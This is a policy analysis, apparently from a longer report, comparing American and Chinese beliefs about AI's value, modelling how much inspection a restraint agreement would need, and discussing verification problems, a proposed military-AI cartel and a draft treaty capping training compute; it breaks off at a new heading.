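American and Chinese government policies on AI overlap a great deal, and the most ambitious companies in both countries want AGI. But the countries differ in how much they spend on the frontier and how soon they seem to expect results. This may be because Beijing has different beliefs about AI, because it shares Washington's beliefs but lacks the chips to act on them, or because it is hiding similar aims.

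### Different beliefs

Kyle Chan, a China analyst at Brookings, supports the first explanation. He told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI.

One test is whether Beijing buys all the advanced chips it can. Its import limits, described earlier, suggest that it does not. Brookings reports that Beijing restricted even the H200 after Washington relaxed its export controls. Sacks had already said that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

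This is the best evidence that the two countries' beliefs differ, but it mainly concerns timing. Beijing may expect a great deal from AGI but think it is a decade or more away, in which case building a chip industry first makes sense. It may also have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again once Chinese companies depended on it. The cap also meant that China could not have caught up in computing power by buying H200s.

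### Different means

Chinese companies may also emphasise efficiency and applications because they cannot afford to compete on scale. Under the spending plans given earlier, the four largest American spenders would invest, on average, about nine times as much a year as Alibaba. Brookings cites a projection that American spending on AI computing infrastructure will exceed $2.8 trillion by 2029.

The gap in chips may be larger. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, an analysis that Anthropic cites puts the total computing power of chips from Huawei, China's main supplier, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic used these figures to argue for export controls, so it had a reason to pick an analysis that showed a wide gap. But the work of Chinese laboratories also suggests a shortage. They have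 put great effort into models that activate only part of their network for each task, and into storing numbers less precisely to save memory. Well-supplied companies use these techniques too, but the techniques help most when chips are scarce.

DeepSeek and Alibaba are the strongest cases for this explanation. Their leaders, Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu, talk about AGI and would presumably train larger models if they had more chips. But we can't infer from their goals whether the state would fund that work.

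A lack of chips cannot fully explain China's focus on applications, however. Most of the tasks in the State Council's 2017 plan were already applications, five years before Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Spending totals cannot settle the question either, because a country that spends little on frontier models may lack interest or means. A more informative measure would be how each country divides its computing power between training frontier models and serving customers. If Chinese companies obtained many more chips and still used most of them for applications, shortages would no longer be a good explanation. Huawei is projected to fall further behind Nvidia, which suggests that Chinese companies will not have that many chips soon.

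It is hard to tell which country is ahead in using AI, as a country that really held the diffusion theory ought to be. Surveys of adoption in the two countries contradict one another, and the answer depends on what one counts. A company may buy an AI tool that few of its employees use, while employees elsewhere use chatbots that their company never bought. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to Brookings. But many of those downloads come from foreign developers, including start-ups in Silicon Valley, so they are evidence that Chinese models are popular, not that Chinese factories use them. China also seems to be ahead in phones that can operate apps for their owners, and the White House's complaint about slow adoption suggests that American officials do not think their country is ahead. This evidence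 doesn't show whether China uses AI widely because its leaders prefer applications or because its companies lack the chips for anything else.

### Similar aims behind different talk

Beijing might also be secretly pursuing the most advanced AI while publicly emphasizing its use in farms and factories. Signs of this would include very large training clusters with no obvious commercial customer, leading researchers who stopped publishing, and a sudden end to open model releases. The public evidence mostly suggests otherwise, as Chinese laboratories still publish detailed technical reports and release most of their leading models openly.

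Anthropic does accuse Chinese laboratories of concealment. According to The Decoder, it says they are close to the frontier partly because they use smuggled chips and American chips in foreign data centres. It also says that three laboratories, including DeepSeek, trained their models on a large scale on the outputs of American ones. If these accusations are right, some Chinese companies want to reach the frontier badly enough to break rules, but the accusations do not show that the government is directing a secret race. A secret military programme is harder to rule out, and intelligence agencies probably know more about this than anyone relying on public sources.

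Americans may also say things they do not fully believe. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies constantly promise AGI within months and that this tilts many policy debates in their favour. A company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars from investors has a reason to promise a very large payoff, and an official who opposes regulation has a reason to warn of a close race with China. Some of the apparent difference between the countries could therefore come from American exaggeration rather than Chinese secrecy.

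Different beliefs about timing and a real shortage of chips, taken together, explain the evidence best. Concealment has the least support.

### How large is the frontier prize?

The two theories could also converge if frontier AI turned out to be less valuable than its believers expect. James Fearon, whose bargaining model appears earlier, argues that it is, at least in military terms. His essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence.

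Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed what keeps a country safe. Before 1945, an army usually had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a country's safety depended on the size of its army, economy and alliances. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous for anyone to invade. For the same reason, even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

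A state with AGI could escape this mutual vulnerability only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack or by blocking nearly all of them after launch. A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real target. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival could make the task harder by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks.

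A near-perfect missile defence faces similar problems. A rival could build missiles that change course unpredictably, send a nuclear device by sea, or smuggle one into a city in advance. Fearon points out that Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. He accepts that AGI could defeat all of these measures if it could control the minds of enemy officers and leaders. But he argues that there is no point in debating policy if we can assume any power we like for AGI.

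This is a strong argument against the idea that the first country with AGI could safely conquer or disarm a major nuclear power, but it does not show that the military advantage would be small. Fearon says that AGI could improve conventional targeting and help a state break into its enemy's command systems. He thinks the first state to use it well might seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital. One of his examples is a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting could help disable American forces early. Taiwan is also where the United States and China are most likely to fight, so even a brief lead could be worth a great deal to either government. On the whole, though, Fearon expects AGI to favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross ground.

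He thinks the greater danger is that AGI would help individuals and small groups build biological or chemical weapons. The United States and China would share an interest in preventing this, although he expects cooperation to be extremely difficult because the same systems would have so many peaceful uses. He takes no position on whether AI might escape human control.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises a related objection to Amodei. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. The best defense of the frontier theory is that sufficiently advanced AI would improve all of those things too. Fearon would reply that factories and armies take time to change and that people have to agree on how to change them, which gives a rival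 time to respond.

Negotiators have to deal with what governments believe they would gain by winning the AI race, whatever the actual gain would be. In the same collection as Fearon's essay, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that a state might attack a rival's AGI programme because it feared a disarming first strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. If both governments accepted Fearon's argument, each would have less to fear from coming second.

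### The difference at the end of 2026

The two governments now seem to disagree only moderately about what AI is for. Both want their industries to use it, their companies to export it and their armed forces to adopt it. They differ more about frontier AI, where the United States has far more chips and money at stake and many influential Americans expect results much sooner. The widest disagreement may be inside the United States, between company leaders who expect superintelligence soon and officials who measure success by market share.

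The difference has probably shrunk since early 2025. Washington has moved from controlling where frontier models are trained towards exporting American technology. Beijing still emphasises applications, but a leading Party journal has warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The White House now says its dialogue with China is about superintelligence, a word that did not appear in its Action Plan. Much of this change is in what officials say, and the difference in spending on frontier AI remains very large.

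Agreeing about what AI is for has not made the two countries compete less. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes both as racing to build the data centres, power plants and models that the rest of the world will use. When both governments measure success by foreign customers, one side's gain is more directly the other's loss. Their views could also diverge again, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may be more receptive to Amodei's proposals than the White House has been.

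## How the value of cheating sets the amount of inspection needed

A government that expects a decisive advantage from frontier AI has more to gain by breaking a restraint agreement than one that expects a slightly better product, so the other parties would want to inspect it more closely. Coe and Vaynman, whose explanation for the rarity of arms control appears earlier, built a mathematical model that can be used to calculate how much more inspection is needed. They wrote about weapons, but the model applies to any capability a state could develop in secret, including a more powerful AI system.

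### The two states in the model

In the basic version, one state might arm and the other monitors it. In each period, the two divide a set of disputed issues worth 1. The monitor starts the period by either offering the arming state a share or acting against it, such as by building up its own arms, imposing sanctions, invading or plotting to overthrow the arming state's government. Coe and Vaynman treat these actions as equivalent because each is expensive and protects the monitor's relative power. "Conflict" refers to any of them.

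If the arming state accepts the offer, it then decides whether to invest in arms. Each investment will probably fail, but the state can try again in the next period. If an investment succeeds, the state has a strong incentive to reveal its new strength, and the monitor has to make better offers from then on.

The arming state also chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. If it stays closed, the monitor can use only its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. If it opens, it might admit inspectors, allow flights over its territory or hand over reports. In either case, the monitor may miss an investment, but it never detects one that did not happen. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would make deals harder to sustain without changing their main results.

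Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and arms whenever it can, and the monitor either tolerates this or starts a conflict. The arming state stays closed because openness would help the monitor win a conflict. It is not trying to keep its arming secret, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix, since both states already know that it will arm.

In a deal, the arming state promises not to arm and the monitor offers it more in return. A closed deal relies on the monitor's own intelligence gathering, as the naval treaties between the world wars did. An open deal also relies on the arming state's cooperation, as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did.

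### What it takes to deter cheating

A closed deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W<sub>n</sub> − V<sub>p</sub>)

The same condition applies to an open deal, with a higher τ, as long as inspection does not help the monitor in a conflict.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Worth today of a payoff of 1 next period | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds | 0.1 |
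| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| k | Cost of one period's investment | 0.05 |
| S | What the two states together save by having a deal | 1 |
| W<sub>n</sub> | What the arming state can get once it is armed | 6 or 9.5 |
| V<sub>p</sub> | What it gets if the monitor catches and punishes it | 1.5 |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. It equals the gain from being armed rather than punished, multiplied by the chance of success and discounted because it comes one period later, minus the cost of the investment.

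The left-hand side is the arming state's expected loss from cheating. The monitor can pay up to S for compliance, because above that it would do better without a deal. It stops paying when it learns of cheating, either because the investment succeeded (probability λ) or because the investment failed and the monitor detected it (probability τ(1 − λ)). If the expected loss is at least as large as the temptation, the arming state has no incentive to cheat. Solving for τ gives the lowest detection rate that will support a deal, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

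A government's theory of AI value affects how much inspection is needed through the difference between W<sub>n</sub> and V<sub>p</sub>. In Coe and Vaynman's nuclear example, a treaty that limits a technically advanced state to a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than one that allows it none, because cheating on the second treaty would change the balance of power more. Similarly, a government that holds the diffusion theory would expect to gain little from secretly training a model somewhat above a cap, while one that holds the frontier theory might expect that model to decide the competition.

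### An illustrative example

The numbers in the table are invented. With δ at 0.9, issues worth 1 in every period have a total value of 10. Suppose that without a deal, a conflict would leave the monitor with 7.5 and the arming state with 1.5. A deal then saves the remaining 1.

If the arming state could get 6 by arming, its temptation to cheat is 0.9 × 0.1 × (6 − 1.5) − 0.05 = 0.355. Its expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 1, or 0.09 + 0.81τ. The two are equal when τ is about 0.33, so the monitor needs about a 33 per cent chance of detecting an investment in each period. Because this chance applies in every period, a state that cheated for five periods without success would escape detection only about one time in seven.

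Now suppose arming would bring 9.5, nearly everything in dispute, as the frontier theory might predict. The temptation then rises to 0.67 and the required detection rate to about 72 per cent.

These minimums assume that the monitor gives the arming state the whole saving of 1 as a reward. With better detection, a smaller reward would be enough. At 72 per cent detection, for instance, a reward of about 0.53 could deter the state that expects 6.

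### How much inspection a state can safely allow

Inspectors might see how well a state guards a base or how few shells it has in store, and the monitor could use this in a conflict. An open deal therefore has to meet a second condition:

1 + δW<sub>o</sub> − k + δ[λW<sub>n</sub> + (1 − λ)V<sub>p</sub>] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W<sub>o</sub> is what the monitor would get from a conflict it started while the other state was open to inspection. In this condition, V<sub>p</sub> is the arming state's payoff without a deal, which is 1.5 in the example. The right-hand side is the total value of the issues, which is 10 in the example.

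The condition takes into account each state's best way of breaking the deal openly. The monitor could attack while its inspectors give it an advantage. The arming state could expel the inspectors first and then arm, which would provoke an immediate response but deny the monitor that advantage. If the two states' expected payoffs from these options added up to more than 10, no division of the issues would keep both in the deal.

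A larger payoff from arming also tightens this limit. In the example, inspection may raise the monitor's conflict payoff from 7.5 to about 8.1 if the arming state could get 6 by arming, but only to about 7.8 if that state could get 9.5. So the state that needs closer inspection can also tolerate less leakage from inspection.

Leaks also raise the detection requirement. A monitor that would do better in a conflict insists on keeping more for itself, which leaves less to reward the other side. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the monitor cannot detect arming at first, and that each ten percentage points of detection it gains shifts 0.1 of the conflict payoffs from the arming state to the monitor.

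| Payoff from arming | Detection needed if nothing leaks | Detection needed with leaks | Most detection that is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 37% | 61% |
| 9.5 | 72% | 81% | 26% |

Any detection rate between 37 and 61 per cent would support a deal in the first row. No rate would support one in the second row, which shows the severe form of the transparency–security trade-off.

The security risk of inspection depends partly on what the treaty limits. A small activity that a state can carry out quickly and pass off as civilian work needs more intrusive inspection. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, while a state could assemble bombs at any one of many military bases and disguise the work as conventional explosives testing. The risk also depends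 on what else is at the site. Inspecting a civilian firm's factory in a country with a free press reveals little of military use, but inspecting an arsenal in a secretive state may reveal a great deal.

### When the two states hold different estimates

Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know every number in the model and that the only secret is whether the arming state is investing. This assumption would not hold for two governments with different theories of AI's value. The following extension is informal and goes beyond what Coe and Vaynman proved.

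Suppose the monitor believes arming is worth 9.5 and the arming state believes it is worth 6. Deterrence depends on the arming state's belief, because that state decides whether to cheat. With the leaks in the table, 37 per cent detection would be enough to deter it, but the monitor would demand 81 per cent based on its own belief. The arming state would consider detection above 61 per cent unsafe and would probably conclude that the monitor wanted to spy. Negotiations between an American government that believed in a decisive prize and a Chinese government that did not could fail in this way, even if Beijing had no strong wish to cheat.

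To avoid this failure, the monitor would need to know what the other side believed but would not have to agree. It could not rely on the other side's word, because, as in the earlier bargaining example, a state that expected 9.5 would also claim to expect 6. The monitor might also ask for a margin of safety in case the other side changed its mind.

The reverse mistake could be more dangerous. If the monitor believed that arming was worth 6 and the arming state believed it was worth 9.5, the monitor would propose light inspection, and the arming state would gladly sign a treaty it expected to gain from breaking. A Chinese government that doubted the value of superintelligence might propose too little inspection of American laboratories for this reason.

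Vaynman argues that intensive monitoring can make a deal possible even when one side does not know how tempted the other is to cheat. In the example, a monitor that could not tell whether the other side expected 6 or 9.5 could demand enough inspection to deter cheating in either case. That would work only if such close inspection were safe.

### When inspection reveals nothing else

Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring does not affect how either side would fare in a conflict, some level of imperfect monitoring will always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. This favours agreement even between states that value the prize very differently. In the example, a 77 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter even a state that could win the full 10 by arming.

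A monitor with very good information loses almost nothing by making a deal. If the other side cheats, the monitor finds out and responds as it would have without a deal. If the other side complies, both avoid the losses from conflict. The temptation to cheat still determines how much inspection the deal needs, but the arming state has no reason to refuse it.

This removes the problem of different estimates. A monitor that fears a payoff of 9.5 from cheating can ask for 72 per cent detection, and a state that expects only 6 can agree without giving anything up, even if it thinks the inspections are excessive.

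In an AI agreement, each side would probably monitor the other and might itself cheat. Coe and Vaynman extend their model to this case, where both states' rewards have to come out of the same saving. Suppose each state would get 4.5 without a deal, inspectors monitor both equally well and reveal nothing else, and the other numbers stay the same.

| First state's payoff from arming | Second state's payoff from arming | Detection needed for both |
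|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 10% |
| 7.75 | 7.75 | 49% |
| 9.5 | 6 | 49% |
| 9.5 | 9.5 | 88% |

The second and third rows require the same amount of inspection, even though only the states in the second row agree about the prize. This is because, with equal monitoring, the amount required depends only on the sum of the two temptations. If the more sceptical state in the third row adopted the other's view, the requirement would rise from 49 to 88 per cent.

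The result for harmless inspection has two limits that matter for AI. One is that inspection can be harmless but still too expensive. Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for inspections as negligible next to the cost of arming or war. Gan, in his model of an AI pause, instead counts the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the security risk. In his example, doubling the cost of monitoring makes the pause unworkable from the start.

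The other limit is speed. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short, so a state can achieve little before the monitor reacts. If the chance of success in each period were 20 per cent instead of 10, deterring the state that expects 6 would take an 81 per cent chance of detection. Even certain detection would not deter the state that expects 9.5, because it would have a one-in-five chance of winning nearly everything before anyone could respond. The monitor could compensate by inspecting more often and responding faster, so that a state could achieve less between inspections.

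Gan's example suggests that this would become harder during a long pause. At the start, a country six months behind a halted leader would need 12 months to catch up. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries would have kept adding chips. If the two countries had equal computing power from the start, catching up would take 4.4 months, and deterrence would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the 12-month case. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly would expect a secret programme to succeed even faster. Under the frontier theory, they would therefore expect cheating to bring a larger prize and to be more likely to succeed before it was caught.

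### Inspectors in Iraq

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of a severe trade-off is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. After the war, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all but its shortest-range missiles, and made the lifting of economic sanctions depend on its cooperation with inspectors. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once the sanctions ended. It had no such weapons when the United States invaded to remove them. Both governments would have been better off with a deal in which Iraq proved it had disarmed.

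Iraq had a strong temptation to cheat. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, and American officials all expected these weapons to shift the balance of power radically in Iraq's favour, and Iraq still had the scientists to rebuild its programmes. American intelligence could not track those programmes without inspectors. It had missed how advanced the nuclear programme was before the war, and much of the biological programme stayed hidden until Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected in 1995. In 2002, American agencies concluded that Iraq was still seeking such weapons, but they relied almost entirely on presumption.

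Only very intrusive inspections could have shown whether Iraq was hiding weapons, and those inspections threatened Saddam's life. The United States was secretly helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspectors posed to the regime. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

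So the two governments agreed about the value of the weapons but still failed to make a deal. They did not share an understanding of how much inspection would harm Iraq.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter based partly on the captured Iraqi records, instead argues that Saddam stopped cooperating mainly because he came to believe that nothing he did would end the sanctions. He told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He had grounds for this belief, since in 1997 the American secretary of state rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. In the model's terms, a deal would have produced a saving, but Iraq expected to receive none of it. The chapter accepts that fear for the regime's safety also mattered, especially after 1998.

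*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) adds that Iraq could find no good way to confess. Both new revelations and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. Saddam's government also struggled to control its own officials, some of whom feared his reaction if they disclosed anything, even with permission. When Iraq disclosed much more after Kamil's defection, foreign governments took this as proof of how well it had deceived them.

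Coe and Vaynman claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This seems too confident, because even harmless inspections would not have persuaded Washington to lift the sanctions. But the sanctions alone do not explain why Iraq specifically obstructed visits to palaces and security offices. An AI agreement could run into both problems, since a state has little reason to admit inspectors if it doubts it will get anything in return.

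### What would make AI inspection harmless enough

A data centre that trains frontier models may contain the models' weights, the methods used to build them and the data of many customers. An inspector who copied the weights would obtain the models' capabilities. In Iraq, the secret most at risk was how to reach Saddam, which was separate from the weapons that inspectors were looking for. In AI, the secret at risk may be the same capability that makes cheating worthwhile. A government that values frontier models highly therefore has reason both to demand close inspection of its rival and to fear inspection of its own data centres.

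The earlier example gives a rough limit on how much inspectors could be allowed to learn. If arming is worth 6, a deal is possible as long as each ten percentage points of detection shifts no more than about 0.15 of the conflict payoffs to the monitor. If arming is worth 9.5, as under the frontier theory, the limit falls to about 0.034, less than a quarter as much.

The ideal inspection would reveal whether a state was complying and nothing else. Inspectors came close to this under the 1987 missile treaty, when they used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful AI systems in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that more research is needed before secure areas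 on AI chips can be used to prove what the chips have been doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues think that states could eventually check large AI projects without exposing models, data or code, but caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools.

In the meantime, governments could send inspectors into data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* presents this access as a substitute for technical tools that do not yet exist. The access could make detection good enough, but it would also give inspectors many more chances to learn things they should not.

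Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspection body that reports only whether each state is complying. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would instead have its inspection body pass everything it learned to the United States and China so that each could reach its own conclusions. Neither would then have to trust the body's judgement, but each would receive whatever the inspectors had found out about the other. A body that kept the details secret would need protection from infiltration, as the CIA's use of inspectors in Iraq shows. States would also have to trust the monitoring equipment, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without relying on processors that both sides have to trust.

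States could also keep sensitive work away from the places that inspectors visit. Coe and Vaynman observe that the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered information useful for bombing them. They argue that this imperfect monitoring may still have been enough. An AI agreement could likewise open large civilian data centres to inspectors and exclude military ones, as long as the excluded sites were too small to train a frontier model. Military and commercial work would be much harder to separate if armed forces ran their systems in the same buildings as commercial developers.

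Inspectors might need little or no access to verify some limits. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and nobody would mistake them for civilian objects. Frontier AI has something in common with both, because a large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite, but satellite images don't show whether it is training a new model or serving customers of an old one. Limiting how many large data centres a country may build would therefore expose fewer secrets than limiting what it may do inside them, but it would also restrict many uses of AI that neither side wants to prevent.

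## Choosing which AI activity to limit

What a government wants a treaty to limit depends on which theory of AI value it holds. A government that holds the frontier theory fears that a rival will train a decisive model, so it wants to limit training runs and the large clusters of chips they need. A government that holds the diffusion theory expects most of the gains, and most of the harm, to come from using AI, so it would rather have rules on misuse, such as cyberattacks and deepfakes, and on who gets access to good models. It would see a limit on computing power, like a limit on electricity, as a limit on economic growth.

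Baker and colleagues list rules on large AI projects that states might one day be able to verify. The table gives four of their examples, adds a limit on chips, and shows whose expected gains from AI each might restrict.

| What the treaty covers | Example of a rule | Prize it mainly restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stop developing a model that poses unmanageable risks | Frontier |
| Chips | Cap the number of AI chips made each year | Both |
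| Large-scale use | Test models and filter their inputs and outputs | Diffusion |
| Military use | Restrict frontier models specialised for war | Military advantage, under either theory |
| Access | Share the best models with other countries | Frontier, while helping diffusion |

Computing power is easier to count than misuse. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that governments can measure computing power and that only a few companies have much of it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, so it can leave evidence before developers finish the model. Misuse often looks like ordinary use until it does harm. Negotiators therefore have a practical reason to write a treaty about training even if one side cares more about use.

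### Which technologies states can inspect

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied why states manage to limit some technologies and not others, and they summarise their findings in Kreps and colleagues' collection. Almost every weapon has related civilian technology, so they looked at how the relationship between military and civilian forms differs from one technology to another. They settled on two properties.

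Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military form of a technology from the civilian form. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they can convert one form into the other. When the two forms are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see more.

Integration is how deeply a technology is built into both military organisations and the civilian economy. When integration is high, inspectors checking one thing may learn about many others, because the same technology is used elsewhere or because unrelated secrets are kept at the same site.

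Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed over time, so they count more than once, for a total of 29 cases.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Treaties were possible with several kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many treaties, with limited inspection or none. |
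| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some treaties, often narrow or with intrusive inspection. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970. Almost no treaties. |

They call the bottom-right cell the "dead zone". Space technology moved into it during the Cold War. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an armed one, and the superpowers agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and companies depended on satellites. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked that the American Space Shuttle count as an anti-satellite weapon. Three rounds of talks on banning such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

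Vaynman and Volpe also place AI in the dead zone. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's army, but an inspector with access to a leading AI model might learn about weapons, intelligence work and commercial products.

Vaynman and Volpe's evidence supports this prediction less firmly than the term "dead zone" suggests. The cell has only five cases, and states did ban one of them, biological weapons, though without a way to verify the ban. The 24 technologies they studied exclude technologies, such as electricity, that only improve weapons, and they describe AI as this kind of technology. They accept that states have had little to gain from limiting the excluded technologies, so the lack of treaties on them does not show that inspection was the obstacle. Their reasoning about AI is plausible, but it goes beyond the cases they studied.

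It also matters which part of AI a treaty covers. AI as a whole has many uses, but only a few organisations train frontier models. If that training took place at dedicated sites, it might be closer to nuclear technology, where inspectors have to look closely but learn little about anything else.

### Why wide adoption makes inspection more costly

China's "AI+" policy and much of the American AI Action Plan aim to increase integration. If they succeed, the same data centres may run models for factories, hospitals, banks and the armed forces. Daley points out that an inspector checking a training run there could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites are used for national security work. A government also has to consider what a rival might use future AI systems to infer from records that inspectors collect today.

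A country that holds the diffusion theory may need less monitoring because it is less tempted to cheat. It may also have more to lose from inspections, because its policy of promoting AI adoption lets inspectors see more of its economy, and each inspection may reveal more.

Widespread adoption of AI makes inspection riskier only where the widely used systems share buildings, chips or models with whatever the treaty limits. Putting AI in tractors, for example, does not make a training cluster more secret. A country could adopt AI everywhere and still keep inspection fairly safe by training its largest models in separate data centres. This would cost more, because a company that can switch chips between training and serving customers leaves fewer of them idle.

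### A cartel to keep military AI separate

Vaynman and Volpe propose that states make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI instead of trying to limit AI itself. The leading states and companies would form a cartel and agree on standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on separate hardware and networks, and record how they reach decisions. Auditors would check that these features were present and working. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI from its members.

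Companies might join because governments are large customers and because exclusion is expensive. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they stood to lose up to $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets.

Companies could still train and sell whatever they liked under the cartel, so it would preserve both the frontier prize and the diffusion prize. That makes the cartel easier to accept, but it would not address the risk of a civilian laboratory losing control of a powerful system.

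The cartel proposal's assumptions also favour the diffusion theory. Vaynman and Volpe accept that members would be tempted to cheat. They think a cartel is possible only if the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries, disguising military AI brings no large or lasting advantage, and the rules do not expose important company secrets. Two governments that held the diffusion theory could believe that all three conditions are met, but a government that expected a decisive prize could not, so it would have little reason to rely on the cartel.

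A watermark can show that an AI system is military, but its absence doesn't prove that a system is civilian, because a government with something to hide would leave it off. Auditors would therefore have to examine unmarked systems too, which brings back the problem of exposing secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe's historical example is only partly encouraging. By the 1970s, the superpowers kept nuclear missiles in underground silos and launched civilian rockets from open pads, which made the two easy to tell apart. But they built the silos to protect the missiles from attack, not to help foreign observers. Armed forces have no similar reason to separate their AI from civilian AI, beyond ordinary security. China's 2017 plan called for military and civilian researchers to exchange technology, and the White House wants the US military to adopt AI quickly.

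### What the draft superintelligence treaty would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes the opposite, that whoever builds superintelligence could destroy everyone. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They want to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

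The main limits are based on the number of computing operations in a training run. They also measure computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |
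| Training between 10<sup>22</sup> operations and these limits | Allowed with approved methods and the consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Free |
| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only at a declared and monitored site |
| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of large clusters |
| Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery | Free |
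| Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train | Controlled or banned |
| Research on better AI chips and ways to make them | Controlled or banned |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, four times the limit. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but the treaty's governing council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, could veto them.

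These rules would limit what both countries could gain from developing frontier AI. The United States would lose more, and the drafters acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead. A Chinese government interested mainly in applications might seem to lose little, since its factories could keep using existing models.

But several provisions would hurt that government too. The limits on chip research would stop China from catching up with Nvidia while leaving Nvidia's existing chips in use. The limits on cheaper training methods would restrict work that Chinese laboratories have specialised in because they lack chips. The council could also cap annual chip production at the amount needed for replacements and "modest expansion", which would limit how many companies could use AI. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch them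 off.

The drafters would restrict research as well as computing operations. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year, so a limit on operations alone would weaken every year. But restricting research extends the treaty from a few enormous training runs to much of the AI and chip industries.

### How inspectors might check training but not use

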